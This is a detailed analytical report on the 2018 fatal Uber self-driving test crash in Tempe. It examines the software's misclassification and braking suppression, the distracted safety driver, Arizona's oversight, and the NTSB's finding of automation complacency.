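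Miller said the cars had a collision every 15,000 miles and, according to Smart Cities Dive, that safety drivers had to take control every one to three miles. He described incidents he thought the company had been slow to investigate, including one in which a car drove along a sidewalk. Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018) mentions a near miss in November 2017 and a reply that such incidents "happen all of the time".

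Much of Miller's email was about the safety drivers. He thought that some lacked proper vetting and training, and that Uber rarely dismissed those who broke the rules. He wanted a second person back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with Uber's own records. Damage nearly every other day would come to about 14 incidents in February alone, whereas the total Uber gave the NTSB was 37 over a year and a half. The most likely explanation is that they counted different things. The NTSB's total covers only cars in self-driving mode, while Miller blamed safety drivers as well as the technology and may have included scrapes that happened while a person was driving. The NTSB's figures on discipline partly support him. Half of the drivers whom Uber caught using a phone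 kept their jobs, but half lost them, so "rarely" looks too strong for that offence.

Miller left Uber the same month. *Uber Whistleblower* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) reports that by August 2019 he was chief safety officer at a company developing driver assistance for trucks, and was accusing other self-driving programmes of "spouting science fiction". By then he had a commercial interest in the argument. The email carries more weight than his later remarks because he wrote it before anyone had died, and because The Information checked its claims with current and former Uber employees (Corbett, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, 2018).

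In five days, Uber could have parked some of the cars and put the spare drivers in the passenger seats of the rest, since it already had the staff and had used two-person crews until the previous autumn. It could not have retrained 254 people or built a safety department in that time.

### What Arizona required

Uber chose the Phoenix area partly for its rules. Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, a summary of the newspaper's findings, quotes a company document that cites a "favorable regulatory environment" and good weather. It reports that Uber had 400 employees and more than 150 self-driving cars in the area. The NTSB's figure of 40 covers only the cars based at the Tempe centre.

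Arizona's governor had opened the state's roads to self-driving cars by executive order in August 2015. The order required state agencies to take "any necessary steps to support" testing. It allowed a car to drive itself provided that someone, in the car or elsewhere, could direct its movements if necessary. It added a few conditions for pilot programmes with universities, such as a driving licence for the operator and proof that the owner could pay for damage. It set up an oversight committee in the governor's office to advise on how to advance the testing. The state's transportation director could have issued further rules, but the order did not direct the department to require an application from companies that wanted to test.

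California had regulated such tests since September 2014 and required companies to apply for a permit. The conditions the NTSB lists include special training for safety drivers, earlier testing away from public roads, and reports of crashes and of how often the automation disengages. They don't include a second person in the car, so a permit alone would not have kept Uber's two-person crews in place, but an official would at least have looked at the company's plans. In San Francisco, regulators quickly halted Uber's tests after an incident at a red light. Arizona took no such step, as the same Fortune article notes.

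A second executive order, dated 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, distinguished between cars with a person inside and cars without one. A company testing empty cars had to state in writing that they met federal safety standards or had an exemption, that they could reach a reasonably safe state on their own if the automation failed, and that they met the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the transportation department had no procedure for checking whether it was true.

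A company testing with a person in the car only had to follow existing laws and regulations. The order did not specify how to train that person, how long they could work or who should check that they were watching the road. Uber always had someone in the car, so it filed no statement, and it did not have to tell the state when it cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

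## What the software and the safety driver did in the last ten seconds

Uber's test cars kept detailed logs of what their sensors detected, how the software labelled each object and what the car planned to do next. Separate cameras filmed the road and the safety driver. Uber gave investigators the data for the whole trip, and the NTSB used it to time the approach to Herzberg in tenths of a second. Volvo's control modules also recorded the car's movements, and their figures agreed with Uber's. The labels and predicted paths come only from Uber's system, so nobody could check them against Volvo's data, but they reflect badly on the company.

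The car was heading north in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand kerb. She had to cross two left-turn lanes and the left through lane before she reached the car's lane.

The table combines the log with the video of the safety driver. Each label and predicted path applied until the next one replaced it.

| Seconds from impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Action |
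|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9.9 | 35.1 | – | – | Car speeds up as the speed limit rises |
| About −6 | 44 | – | – | Safety driver looks down |
| −5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection |
| −5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| −4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| −3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | None |
| −3.8 to −2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left lane | Car plans to slow for a right turn |
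| −2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| −2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
| −1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer round her |
| −1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency detected; action suppression begins |
| About −1 | – | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Safety driver looks up |
| −0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Action suppression ends; alert sounds; car plans a gradual slowdown |
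| −0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Safety driver steers left, which switches off the automation |
| +0.7 | 37 | – | – | Safety driver brakes |

The car began to slow before the emergency for a planned right turn at the next junction, about 400 feet beyond the crash site, and not for Herzberg.

### Why detection at 5.6 seconds did not help

The car was about 350 feet from Herzberg when its radar first detected her. It could have stopped in that distance by braking at less than 0.2 g (about 2 m/s²), which is gentler than most drivers brake for a red light.

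The car's radar and lidar, which work in the dark, had detected Herzberg well before she became visible in the video from the forward-facing cameras, so darkness doesn't explain the failure. In the video, she appears only about two seconds before the impact, starting with her shoes.

The car did not necessarily slow down for an object it detected. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software tracked each object, calculated its speed and heading, and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then assigned the object a goal typical of its label, and used that goal and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to predict its possible paths. The car changed its plans only if one of those paths crossed its own.

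Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's tracking history and treated the object as new. Without past positions, it could not detect that Herzberg was walking across the road. At 5.2 seconds before impact, the lidar registered her as an unknown object whose speed the software could not determine. A second later, the software relabeled her as a vehicle and again stopped using her history. She kept that label for 0.3 seconds, just long enough for the software to predict her path, and then the label began switching back and forth.

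The way the software assigned goals to objects made this worse. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. So until Herzberg reached the car's lane, the software predicted under every label that she would stay out of the car's path, either standing still to its left or moving along the next lane in the same direction as the car.

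Even if the software had labelled the woman a pedestrian, it might still not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only when there was a crosswalk nearby. It could also predict a crossing from her observed movement, but only if it consistently identified her as a pedestrian, and it never identified her as one. The NTSB attributes both the wrong label and the wrong predicted path to the missing crosswalk, but its account of the design explains only the path. The software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, and the report doesn't establish why it failed to recognise this one. Pushing a bicycle may have made her harder to classify, because it gave her features of two categories.

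*What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of how to assign responsibility for such systems, attributes the failure to the lost path information. That is true of the first few seconds but seems incomplete for the later ones. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, the log shows that the software classified Herzberg continuously as a bicycle. This gave it about a second of new history, in which she must have moved several feet sideways, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal it assigned to bicycles apparently outweighed her actual movement, though the prediction also drew on factors that the log does not list.

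Driving software can lose an object's tracking history for other reasons. In the tests described in *ADPerf* (2025), overloaded software dropped some of its sensor frames. If it failed to detect an obstacle for more than a second, it treated the obstacle as gone. When the obstacle reappeared, the software had no record of its past positions and predicted its path poorly. The car in the tests then froze because it kept recalculating its route, whereas Uber's kept driving.

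*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue for written, testable standards. One example would require software to label an object correctly in at least four of every five frames. Uber's safety drivers routinely encountered jaywalkers, so the company had suitable recordings for such a test. The test would have caught both the switching labels and a label that was steady but wrong. But the software also needed a test of whether its predicted paths matched the paths people then took.

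At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane. It planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking, but within 0.3 seconds this was no longer possible.

### Slowing down when the software is unsure

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that Uber's car could safely have slowed while the software was still working out what was ahead, because no other cars were on the road. It puts this period of uncertainty at more than six seconds. The log shows only 4.4 seconds between first detection and the emergency, but that was still long enough for slowing to matter.

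By 4.2 seconds before the impact, the software had changed its label for Herzberg twice. If the car had begun braking then at 2 m/s² (about 0.2 g), it would have reached her path roughly a second and a half later than it did, at under 20 mph. She would probably have walked clear by then.

On an empty road at night, braking gently for a doubtful object adds a few seconds to the trip. A car that slowed for every doubtful object would be unpleasant to ride in and might get hit from behind, as Uber's test cars already had been. But an object whose label keeps changing is a better reason to slow down than one the software has failed to name, because at least some of its labels must be wrong.

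### The one-second wait

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more braking than its normal limits allowed. Those limits were 7 m/s² (0.71 g) for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk, which is how fast deceleration builds up. Under these limits, the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to maximum braking.

When the software detected an emergency, it began "action suppression", holding back its planned braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her that action suppression had started.

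If the danger remained after the wait, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent a collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

These rules made it unlikely that the car could avoid a crash on its own in an emergency. A situation counted as an emergency because normal braking was already insufficient, and a second later, with the car closer and still moving fast, it would be even less sufficient. Braking could work only if something else had changed, such as a pedestrian stepping back or the car ahead speeding up. If the hazard stayed in the way, the software would sound the alert.

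Uber told investigators that it introduced the wait because of false alarms, in which the software might make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid a danger that did not exist. In *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, Brad Templeton, a software engineer who writes about self-driving cars, infers that false alarms were so common that a car that braked for all of them would have been impossible to ride in. He points out that sudden braking can injure people who aren't wearing seat belts and surprise the driver behind.

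That is a good reason to check before braking hard, but a much weaker one for holding back once the check has failed to rule out the hazard. The NTSB likewise accepted that briefly suppressing braking could be reasonable in an unfinished system, but criticised combining this with a design that did not brake for a collision the car could no longer avoid.

Some accounts of the crash still use figures from the NTSB's May 2018 *Preliminary Report*. It put the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and the braking threshold at 6.5 m/s², and stated that Uber did not enable emergency braking under computer control and had not designed the system to alert the driver. Later reports corrected this. The software could brake up to its limit in some emergencies, and it did sound an alert in Tempe, 0.2 seconds before impact.

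The software suppressed braking in every emergency, before it had determined whether the danger was real. The log therefore does not show that it dismissed Herzberg as a false alarm, as Templeton points out in *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*.

### What braking could still have done

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s). Based on the speeds logged from then on, it was about 22.3 metres (73 feet) from the point of impact.

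A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. The Tempe police found that this car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9.0 m/s². At that rate it needed 20.7 metres, so it would have stopped about 1.5 metres short of Herzberg.

If the car brakes less hard, its speed after a distance d is the square root of v² − 2ad, where v is its initial speed and a is its deceleration. At Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², it would have hit the pedestrian at 17 to 18 mph.

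That calculation assumes that the car's deceleration reaches 7 m/s² instantly, which the jerk limit did not allow. If deceleration instead builds from zero at 5 m/s³, the car slows by 2.5t² metres per second in the first t seconds. It would have covered the 22.3 metres in 1.23 seconds, before braking reached its maximum, and hit her at about 35 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before the impact | Result |
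|---|---|
| 0.92 g at once | Stops about 5 feet short |
| 0.71 g at once | Impact at 17 to 18 mph |
| Up to 0.71 g, building at 5 m/s³ | Impact at about 35 mph |
| What the car did | Impact at 39 mph |

A delay of a tenth of a second in applying the brakes would use up the five-foot margin in the top row, and real brakes take time to respond. Templeton similarly concluded from the preliminary figures in his first post that the car would have barely touched her or stopped inches short of her. He later added that this assumed instant decisions and instant braking.

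The 35 mph figure is probably a little high, since the car was already slowing for its turn at about 1 m/s². If the braking had built up from that rate instead of from zero, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 31 mph. The figures also don't account for the extra time that braking gives a pedestrian to keep walking. If the car had braked at 0.71 g immediately, it would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later than it did. Herzberg might have walked another two feet in that time, which was probably not quite enough to get herself and the bicycle clear.

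The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a collision at 17 or 18 mph would have had about a fifth of the energy of the actual one, and a collision at 35 mph about four-fifths. Removing the one-second wait alone would have changed nothing, because the software still couldn't have avoided the collision within its limits, and its rules prevented it from braking hard in that case. Removing that restriction too, while keeping the jerk limit, would have helped only modestly.

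When the wait ended, the car was less than 12 feet from Herzberg. Even braking at 0.92 g from there would have reduced the impact speed only to about 36 mph.

The same method shows that the car could have stopped in time if it had begun ordinary braking, building at 5 m/s³ to 7 m/s² and holding there, as late as about 2.2 seconds before the impact. At that moment the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. This supports Templeton's view that the earlier failure of prediction caused the crash and the suppressed braking made it more severe.

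### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking could brake for pedestrians and cyclists. Switching on Uber's automation disabled it, along with the car's collision warning and the system that checked whether the driver was alert.

Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to turn off the car's built-in automatic braking while Uber's self-driving system was running. Both companies gave investigators two reasons for turning it off. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize between braking commands from the two systems.

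These were real engineering problems, and switching off one system was the simplest solution. Doing so broke no federal standard, since the government did not require automatic emergency braking. But Volvo's system would brake to soften a collision, and the Uber system that replaced it would not. The NTSB found that Uber's collision avoidance was in some respects worse than Volvo's, and Volvo's later simulations suggest that its system would probably have prevented the crash.

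By December 2018 Uber had solved these problems by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority over the brakes. Uber's internal review after the crash had called for an independent system that would brake automatically when a common type of collision was imminent, and the test cars had always carried much of the equipment for such a system.

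Volvo's system would have been particularly useful for the mistake that Uber's software made, because it had its own way of recognising pedestrians and so a better chance of identifying Herzberg correctly. A second copy of Uber's software would probably have labelled her just as badly.

### Where the safety driver was looking

The car spent 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. According to the NTSB, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the moving time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 40 mph to travel more than a quarter of a mile.

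That long look came about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the first lap of the loop, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg. The automation kept the car in its lane without incident.

The NTSB found that Vasquez looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. Tempe police made their own count from the video and found 204 downward looks in nine clips, 166 of them while the car was moving, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) reports more than 200 in 22 minutes, or about nine a minute. The NTSB's count works out at nearly eight a minute, so the two are broadly consistent even though they cover different periods.

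The length of the safety driver's glances and the share of time they took up are much stronger evidence of neglect than their number, because drivers look at mirrors and instruments all the time, and a safety driver also had a tablet to check. Which phone she was looking at became important in the criminal case, but the video does not show it because the bottom of the console was out of the camera's view.

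The safety driver, who was responsible for catching the software's mistakes, began her last look down about six seconds before the impact, slightly before the radar first detected Herzberg. She looked away from the road for about five seconds, while the software was giving Herzberg one label after another.

Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact, shortly after action suppression had begun. No sound from the car had prompted her, since the alert came 0.8 seconds later. She began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was about a foot from Herzberg. Steering also switched off the automation and its planned slowdown. The data do not show whether the slowdown had begun.

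The safety driver took about a second to look up, see Herzberg and turn the wheel, which is not a slow reaction for someone who has just returned her eyes to the road.

### The software waited for a person who was relying on it

During action suppression, the software held back braking for one second, partly so that the safety driver could take control, but it gave her no signal that it was doing so. A driver could use that second only if she had already noticed the hazard and was reacting to it. A driver who first noticed the hazard when the second began would have spent most or all of it working out what to do.

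The software also could not detect whether the safety driver, Vasquez, was looking at the road or at her lap, because the camera facing her only made recordings. The one-second wait was the same in either case.

Templeton suggests in *Don't watch TV while safety driving* that the car should have braked moderately and sounded an alert, which would have reduced the severity of the impact and roused an inattentive driver. An alert at the start of action suppression would have made little difference in Tempe, because Vasquez looked up about 0.2 seconds later, but it could have helped a driver who was still looking down. To help Herzberg, the warning had to come earlier, while the software kept changing its label for her, but the software was not set up to warn the driver about those changes.

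We don't know what Vasquez believed the car would do in an emergency. She had been trained on its limitations, and Uber had told her that intervening was her job. But looking down for 26.5 seconds in a moving car makes sense only if you expect the car to manage without you for that long. The car had managed each time she looked down earlier that evening. That was evidence that it could follow its lane on a familiar road, but not that it would brake for a pedestrian.

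## The federal investigation and its finding of automation complacency, 2018 to 2019

The NTSB learned of the crash on 19 March 2018 and sent a team to Tempe to examine the road, the car, Uber's operations and the people involved. The agency's three board members adopted the final report on 19 November 2019. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg, who agreed with the result, added the only separate statement.

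The board ruled out several explanations, including Vasquez's experience, drugs, fatigue and a mechanical fault in the car. Its evidence was weakest on fatigue. Vasquez got home from her previous shift at 3.15 that morning and had a chance to sleep for about seven hours. She then drove to Tucson to see her family and back, about 109 miles each way, before starting work at 7.30 p.m. The board relied on interviews, phone records and witnesses, and found no sign that she was tired. She had a long day before her night shift, but tiredness is a poor explanation for why she looked back at the same spot 23 times in three minutes.

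### The probable cause and the contributing factors

The NTSB set out the causes in this order:

1. The probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone visually distracted her throughout the trip.
2. Uber ATG contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against their automation complacency. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.
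3. Two further factors were the crossing of North Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk by an "impaired pedestrian", and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Eleven of the 19 detailed findings concern Uber, and two concern Vasquez's conduct. All six recommendations went to Uber, government agencies or an association of state officials.

The board found only that Herzberg's crossing was "possibly" due to the effects of drugs. Her blood contained 2.126 micrograms of methamphetamine per millilitre, which the board considered strong evidence of impairment. She could have seen the car's headlights from 350 feet away, but the board couldn't tell whether she overlooked the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake.

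The median Herzberg crossed from had brick paving that looked like a footpath and signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet to the north. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The board described the paving but did not list it as a factor. It also held that anyone testing in a city should expect people to cross away from crosswalks, so Herzberg's decision to cross there does little to excuse a test car that was unprepared for her.

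The board did not list NHTSA among the contributing factors, although elsewhere in the report it called the agency's process for reviewing developers' safety plans inadequate. Landsberg wrote that the board had "chastised" NHTSA for failing to lead the states. The board did not explain why it counted Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing factor but not NHTSA's.

### The verdict on Uber's safety culture

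The board found Uber deficient in all four parts of a safety management system (SMS), a formal programme for managing risk that the Federal Aviation Administration promotes and other transport industries have adopted.

| Part of an SMS | Purpose | The board's criticism of Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods, processes and responsibilities | No corporate safety plan; drug-testing policy applied only sporadically |
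| Safety risk management | Decides whether risks need new or better controls | Too few layers of safety redundancy around an unfinished system |
| Safety assurance | Keeps checking that the controls work | Cameras in every car, but little review of the video |
| Safety promotion | Builds good habits through training and communication | No individual sign-off on key policies; uneven enforcement by supervisors |

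The criticism of safety assurance relates most closely to the crash. Uber relied on the driver's attention as its main protection in an emergency but rarely checked it, although it had the means to. The risk-management criticism is also strong, because Uber removed both Volvo's automatic braking and the second person in the car without fully replacing either. The other two criticisms matter less here, since drug tests and signed policies probably would not have prevented the crash.

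The broader claim, that a poor safety culture produced all these failings, is harder to test. The board defined safety culture as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies behind an organisation's approach to safety. Its evidence was mostly missing plans, unenforced rules and managers without safety training. Those are good reasons to call Uber's safety management inadequate, but they aren't independent evidence of what people at Uber valued. If the lapses are the only evidence of a bad culture, the culture can't also explain them. Dekker and Hollnagel had made the same objection to the word "complacency".

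The board's final report does not mention an email in which Robbie Miller, a manager, complained that his colleagues dismissed near misses. The email would have helped because it is direct evidence of their attitudes.

### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

Tempe police went back to the site at 10 p.m. on 22 March, when the lighting was the same as on the night of the crash. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood with a bicycle at several points along the path Herzberg had probably taken. Another officer drove the Uber car towards the first at 5 mph and could see her at the edge of the left-turn lane from 637 feet away.

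At 44 mph, a car takes almost ten seconds to cover 637 feet. But the officer driving in the test knew what to look for and was barely moving, so 637 feet is the longest sighting distance anyone could expect. The test shows that Herzberg could be seen in the dark, but it does not show when an ordinary driver would have noticed her. NTSB investigators at the scene also found that visibility was considerably better than in the car's video, in which she seemed to emerge from blackness.

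The board therefore used a more cautious starting point. When the radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car was still finishing a curve, and drivers on a curve don't usually look outside their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet away, just as Herzberg entered the neighbouring lane. An attentive driver would normally have been looking in that direction by then.

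The board calculated that a driver who braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight would have stopped in time. The limit was 3.5 seconds when measured from the first radar detection. The board used these two figures to estimate that an attentive driver had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

The stopping formula from the previous section gives a longer limit. At 44 mph (19.7 m/s) and a deceleration of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²), the car stops in about 21.4 metres, or 70 feet. That leaves 173 feet of the straight to cover before braking, which takes about 2.7 seconds. At the logged speed of 44.8 mph, the limit is 2.6 seconds.

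The board seems to have subtracted the whole stopping time from the time left before the impact. It put the stopping time at 2.1 seconds, and 5.6 minus 2.1 is exactly 3.5. For the straight, the same subtraction gives 1.8 seconds, close to the board's 1.9. Because a braking car covers less ground than one travelling at full speed, the driver had about three-quarters of a second more than the board allowed, although slow-acting brakes would use up some of it.

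The safety driver also did not need to stop completely. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a press report of a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear, which takes about 0.4 seconds at a brisk walk. Full braking from about 0.9 seconds before the impact would have delayed the car by that long, so an attentive driver would have had about three seconds on the straight to react.

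The finding that an attentive driver would probably have avoided or softened the crash is therefore sound. But the calculation is for a person who brakes on seeing a pedestrian in the road, as an ordinary driver would. A safety driver first has to decide whether the car will respond to the pedestrian, and Uber had told its safety drivers not to intervene unless a collision was imminent. The car gave no sign of what it had detected. It was also slowing slightly for its right turn, which could have looked like a response to Herzberg. A safety driver would have spent some of those two to four seconds deciding whether to trust the car.

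### What Volvo's braking and Uber's later software might have done

Volvo simulated the crash with its factory-fitted systems switched on. It took Herzberg's movements from the car's video and created 20 variations, changing her walking speed and crossing angle. In each variation she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and the driver did nothing.

The simulated system recognised the danger at 50 metres (164 feet). It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the time of the actual impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

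The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is a large assumption at night with a person pushing a bicycle. Volvo also had an interest in showing that its system worked. According to the NTSB, the pedestrian and cyclist function operated at up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the braking would have begun. The function could cut the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. From about 43 mph, the car would still hit at 13 mph or more, so the simulated impacts at under 10 mph look somewhat optimistic.

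A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, avoids some of these problems because it used a real 2017 XC90, travelling at the speed of the Tempe car, and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB reports that the Volvo either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced its speed before hitting it. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment, which avoided an adult dummy crossing the road at speeds of up to 37 mph. Together these results make it likely that Volvo's braking would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe, though 17 out of 20 is not a reliable estimate of the odds.

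The warning alone, sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, could have made Vasquez look up about a second and a half earlier than she did. She would then have had a little over a second to start braking hard enough to stop.

Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres (290 feet), 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which prevented the collision. This is the weakest of the three tests because Uber's engineers had revised the software after studying this crash. The result shows that they had fixed a known failure, but it is little evidence of how the car would have handled an unfamiliar one.

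The board held that removing the event tagger, the second person in the car, took away a layer of protection. That view is reasonable, but nobody tested what a second person would have done, so no results comparable to Volvo's or Thatcham's support it.

An attentive driver, Volvo's braking system, or better software would each probably have prevented the crash. The fact that the crash would probably not have happened without the driver's failure therefore can't explain why the board called that failure the probable cause and listed Uber's as contributing factors. The board gave no rule for the distinction. It may have put the driver's failure first because it was closest in time to the impact and because preventing the crash was the driver's job.

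### From a distracted driver to automation complacency

The video shows Vasquez repeatedly looking down, and streaming records show a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip. The finding that she was complacent about the automation goes beyond this evidence by offering a reason for her behaviour. The board called her 26.5-second look on the first lap a "clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". It then turned to research on how people monitor machines.

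The board argued that people watch automation less carefully when it seldom fails. It cited laboratory work by Parasuraman and others, studies of air traffic control and aviation crashes, and its own investigation of the *Royal Majesty*, a passenger ship that ran aground near Nantucket in 1995. It had also found overreliance on automation in two Tesla crashes, the one at Williston and one in Culver City, California, in January 2018, when a car hit a stationary fire engine. From this it concluded that Vasquez's prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency".

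All of this evidence is about other people, and the main evidence about Vasquez herself is that she had completed the same loop 73 times with the automation on. Landsberg gave those 73 successful trips as the reason Vasquez looked at her phone so often in a moving car, which is a plausible explanation.

Calling those trips "successful" may be too simple, though. If the car had just met Uber's target of 13 miles per intervention, the safety driver would have taken over about 60 times in 73 laps, or about 820 miles. The board did not report how often she actually did. If nearly all of those takeovers were for small mistakes, she could still have come to trust the car in dangerous situations.

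The timing of Vasquez's phone use fits poorly with the board's explanation. About 15 minutes before the drive, while the car was still in Uber's garage, she took a phone out of her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. She looked towards the console and handled something there several times before reaching the public road. The programme began streaming at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before she got there. Since she had not yet begun monitoring the car, a long watch can't have worn down her attention.

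Setting up the programme before leaving counts against the vigilance decrement as the reason she started watching. It counts much less against trust built up over months, because someone who has learned that the car usually drives without trouble might well prepare this way. The preparation even suggests that she expected to have attention to spare.

It also makes her behaviour look more like a choice. Uber banned phones at the wheel, and Arizona law prohibits drivers from watching images on a screen. In the simulator experiments, participants missed failures while doing other tasks the experimenters had assigned, whereas nobody had asked Vasquez to watch television. Complacency might explain why she thought watching was safe, but not why she was willing to break the rule.

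Vasquez was complacent by Parasuraman and Manzey's strict definition, since she checked the road far less than her job required and missed a hazard as a result. The board's definition adds that this typically happens because the system rarely fails, but the board had no direct evidence that this was her reason. Footage of earlier shifts could have provided some, but the board's report describes only the footage from the night of the crash. If she had started using her phone only after months of smooth driving, learned trust would be the better explanation. If she had used it from her first solo shift, or just as often when driving manually, her phone use would look more like a habit.

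Whether Vasquez trusted the car too much or simply wanted to watch the programme hardly matters for judging Uber. Researchers had documented complacency for decades, and the company had caught 18 of its drivers using phones. An alarm that sounded when the driver looked away for too long would have worked in either case. The finding that Uber failed to guard against complacency therefore holds even if Vasquez was not a typical case of it. The reason matters a good deal for judging her, because even a conscientious person can become complacent without noticing, whereas starting a television programme is a deliberate act.

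Some critics think the board's own reasoning should have led it to a different main cause. Visual Expert, a website about human factors, calls the conclusions "highly surprising" because the NTSB accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automation but still put the safety driver's failure to monitor first. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, took both positions in *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), his Senate testimony for the day after the vote. He repeated the probable cause and, in discussing driver assistance, wrote that drivers do badly at tasks "requiring passive vigilance".

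The critics are right that if almost anyone in that seat would have stopped watching, Vasquez's failure to watch explains little, and Uber's decision to depend on her explains much more. But Visual Expert goes too far in calling complacency "inevitable". The experiments don't show that everyone stops looking, let alone that every safety driver would look away from the road for a third of a drive. The board could reasonably expect more of Vasquez than she gave. Its reasoning was weaker when it called her behaviour typical but still treated it as the main thing that went wrong.

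Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people assign responsibility for automated systems, argued in MIT Technology Review that safety drivers have little influence over the design of the systems they work with but face the worst consequences when those systems fail. This is a strong argument for dividing responsibility differently, but it applies less well to the phone, which was one of the few things in the car that Vasquez controlled.

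Landsberg also applied the word "complacency" to Uber's managers. In his account, they removed the second person from the car partly because "everything was going so well". Uber gave a different reason, and Landsberg's explanation fits badly with reports that the cars were struggling to meet their target. The managers were also relying on people whose work they rarely checked, which is a different mistake from failing to monitor an automated system, even if the two feel much the same.

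### Analyses that start with the system

Academic researchers have re-examined the crash with methods designed to find causes beyond the person at the wheel. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the crash to choose one for a possible British road-accident investigation branch. They compared the methods on how much of the system they covered, how well they matched current theory, how sound they were and how easy they were to use.

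The researchers preferred AcciMap, a chart that arranges decisions and events in levels, from the vehicle and the road at the bottom to governments and international bodies at the top. Arrows show how one event influenced another. A companion chart, the Actor Map, lists everyone who could have affected the outcome. For the Tempe crash, they found 19 such actors and 39 decisions, actions and events, and concluded that collisions don't result from a single point of failure.

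Their recommendations differ in emphasis from the board's. They suggested putting two people in each test car, both with controls, so the pair could regularly swap between watching the road and recording data. They wanted companies to run pilot studies with human drivers before testing, and the city to fence off medians that encouraged people to cross. For situations like Vasquez's, they advised putting phones in the glovebox before the car moves.

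Stanton and colleagues published their analysis before the NTSB's final report and relied on the preliminary report and news coverage. They wrongly wrote that Herzberg died in hospital and that the road was unlit. They acknowledge that AcciMap had an advantage in the comparison because one set of criteria came from Jens Rasmussen, the safety researcher whose work underlies the method. They also found little evidence on whether different analysts would draw the same chart.

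A more basic problem is that an AcciMap doesn't show how much each item mattered. The absence of international standards and the driver looking down each get a box. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, a conference paper on the same analysis, Stanton and Salmon describe the wider influences as "necessary" for the collision. That is plausible for some of them, but drawing an arrow doesn't establish it. The Volvo and Thatcham tests are better evidence, because the testers changed one thing and looked at the result.

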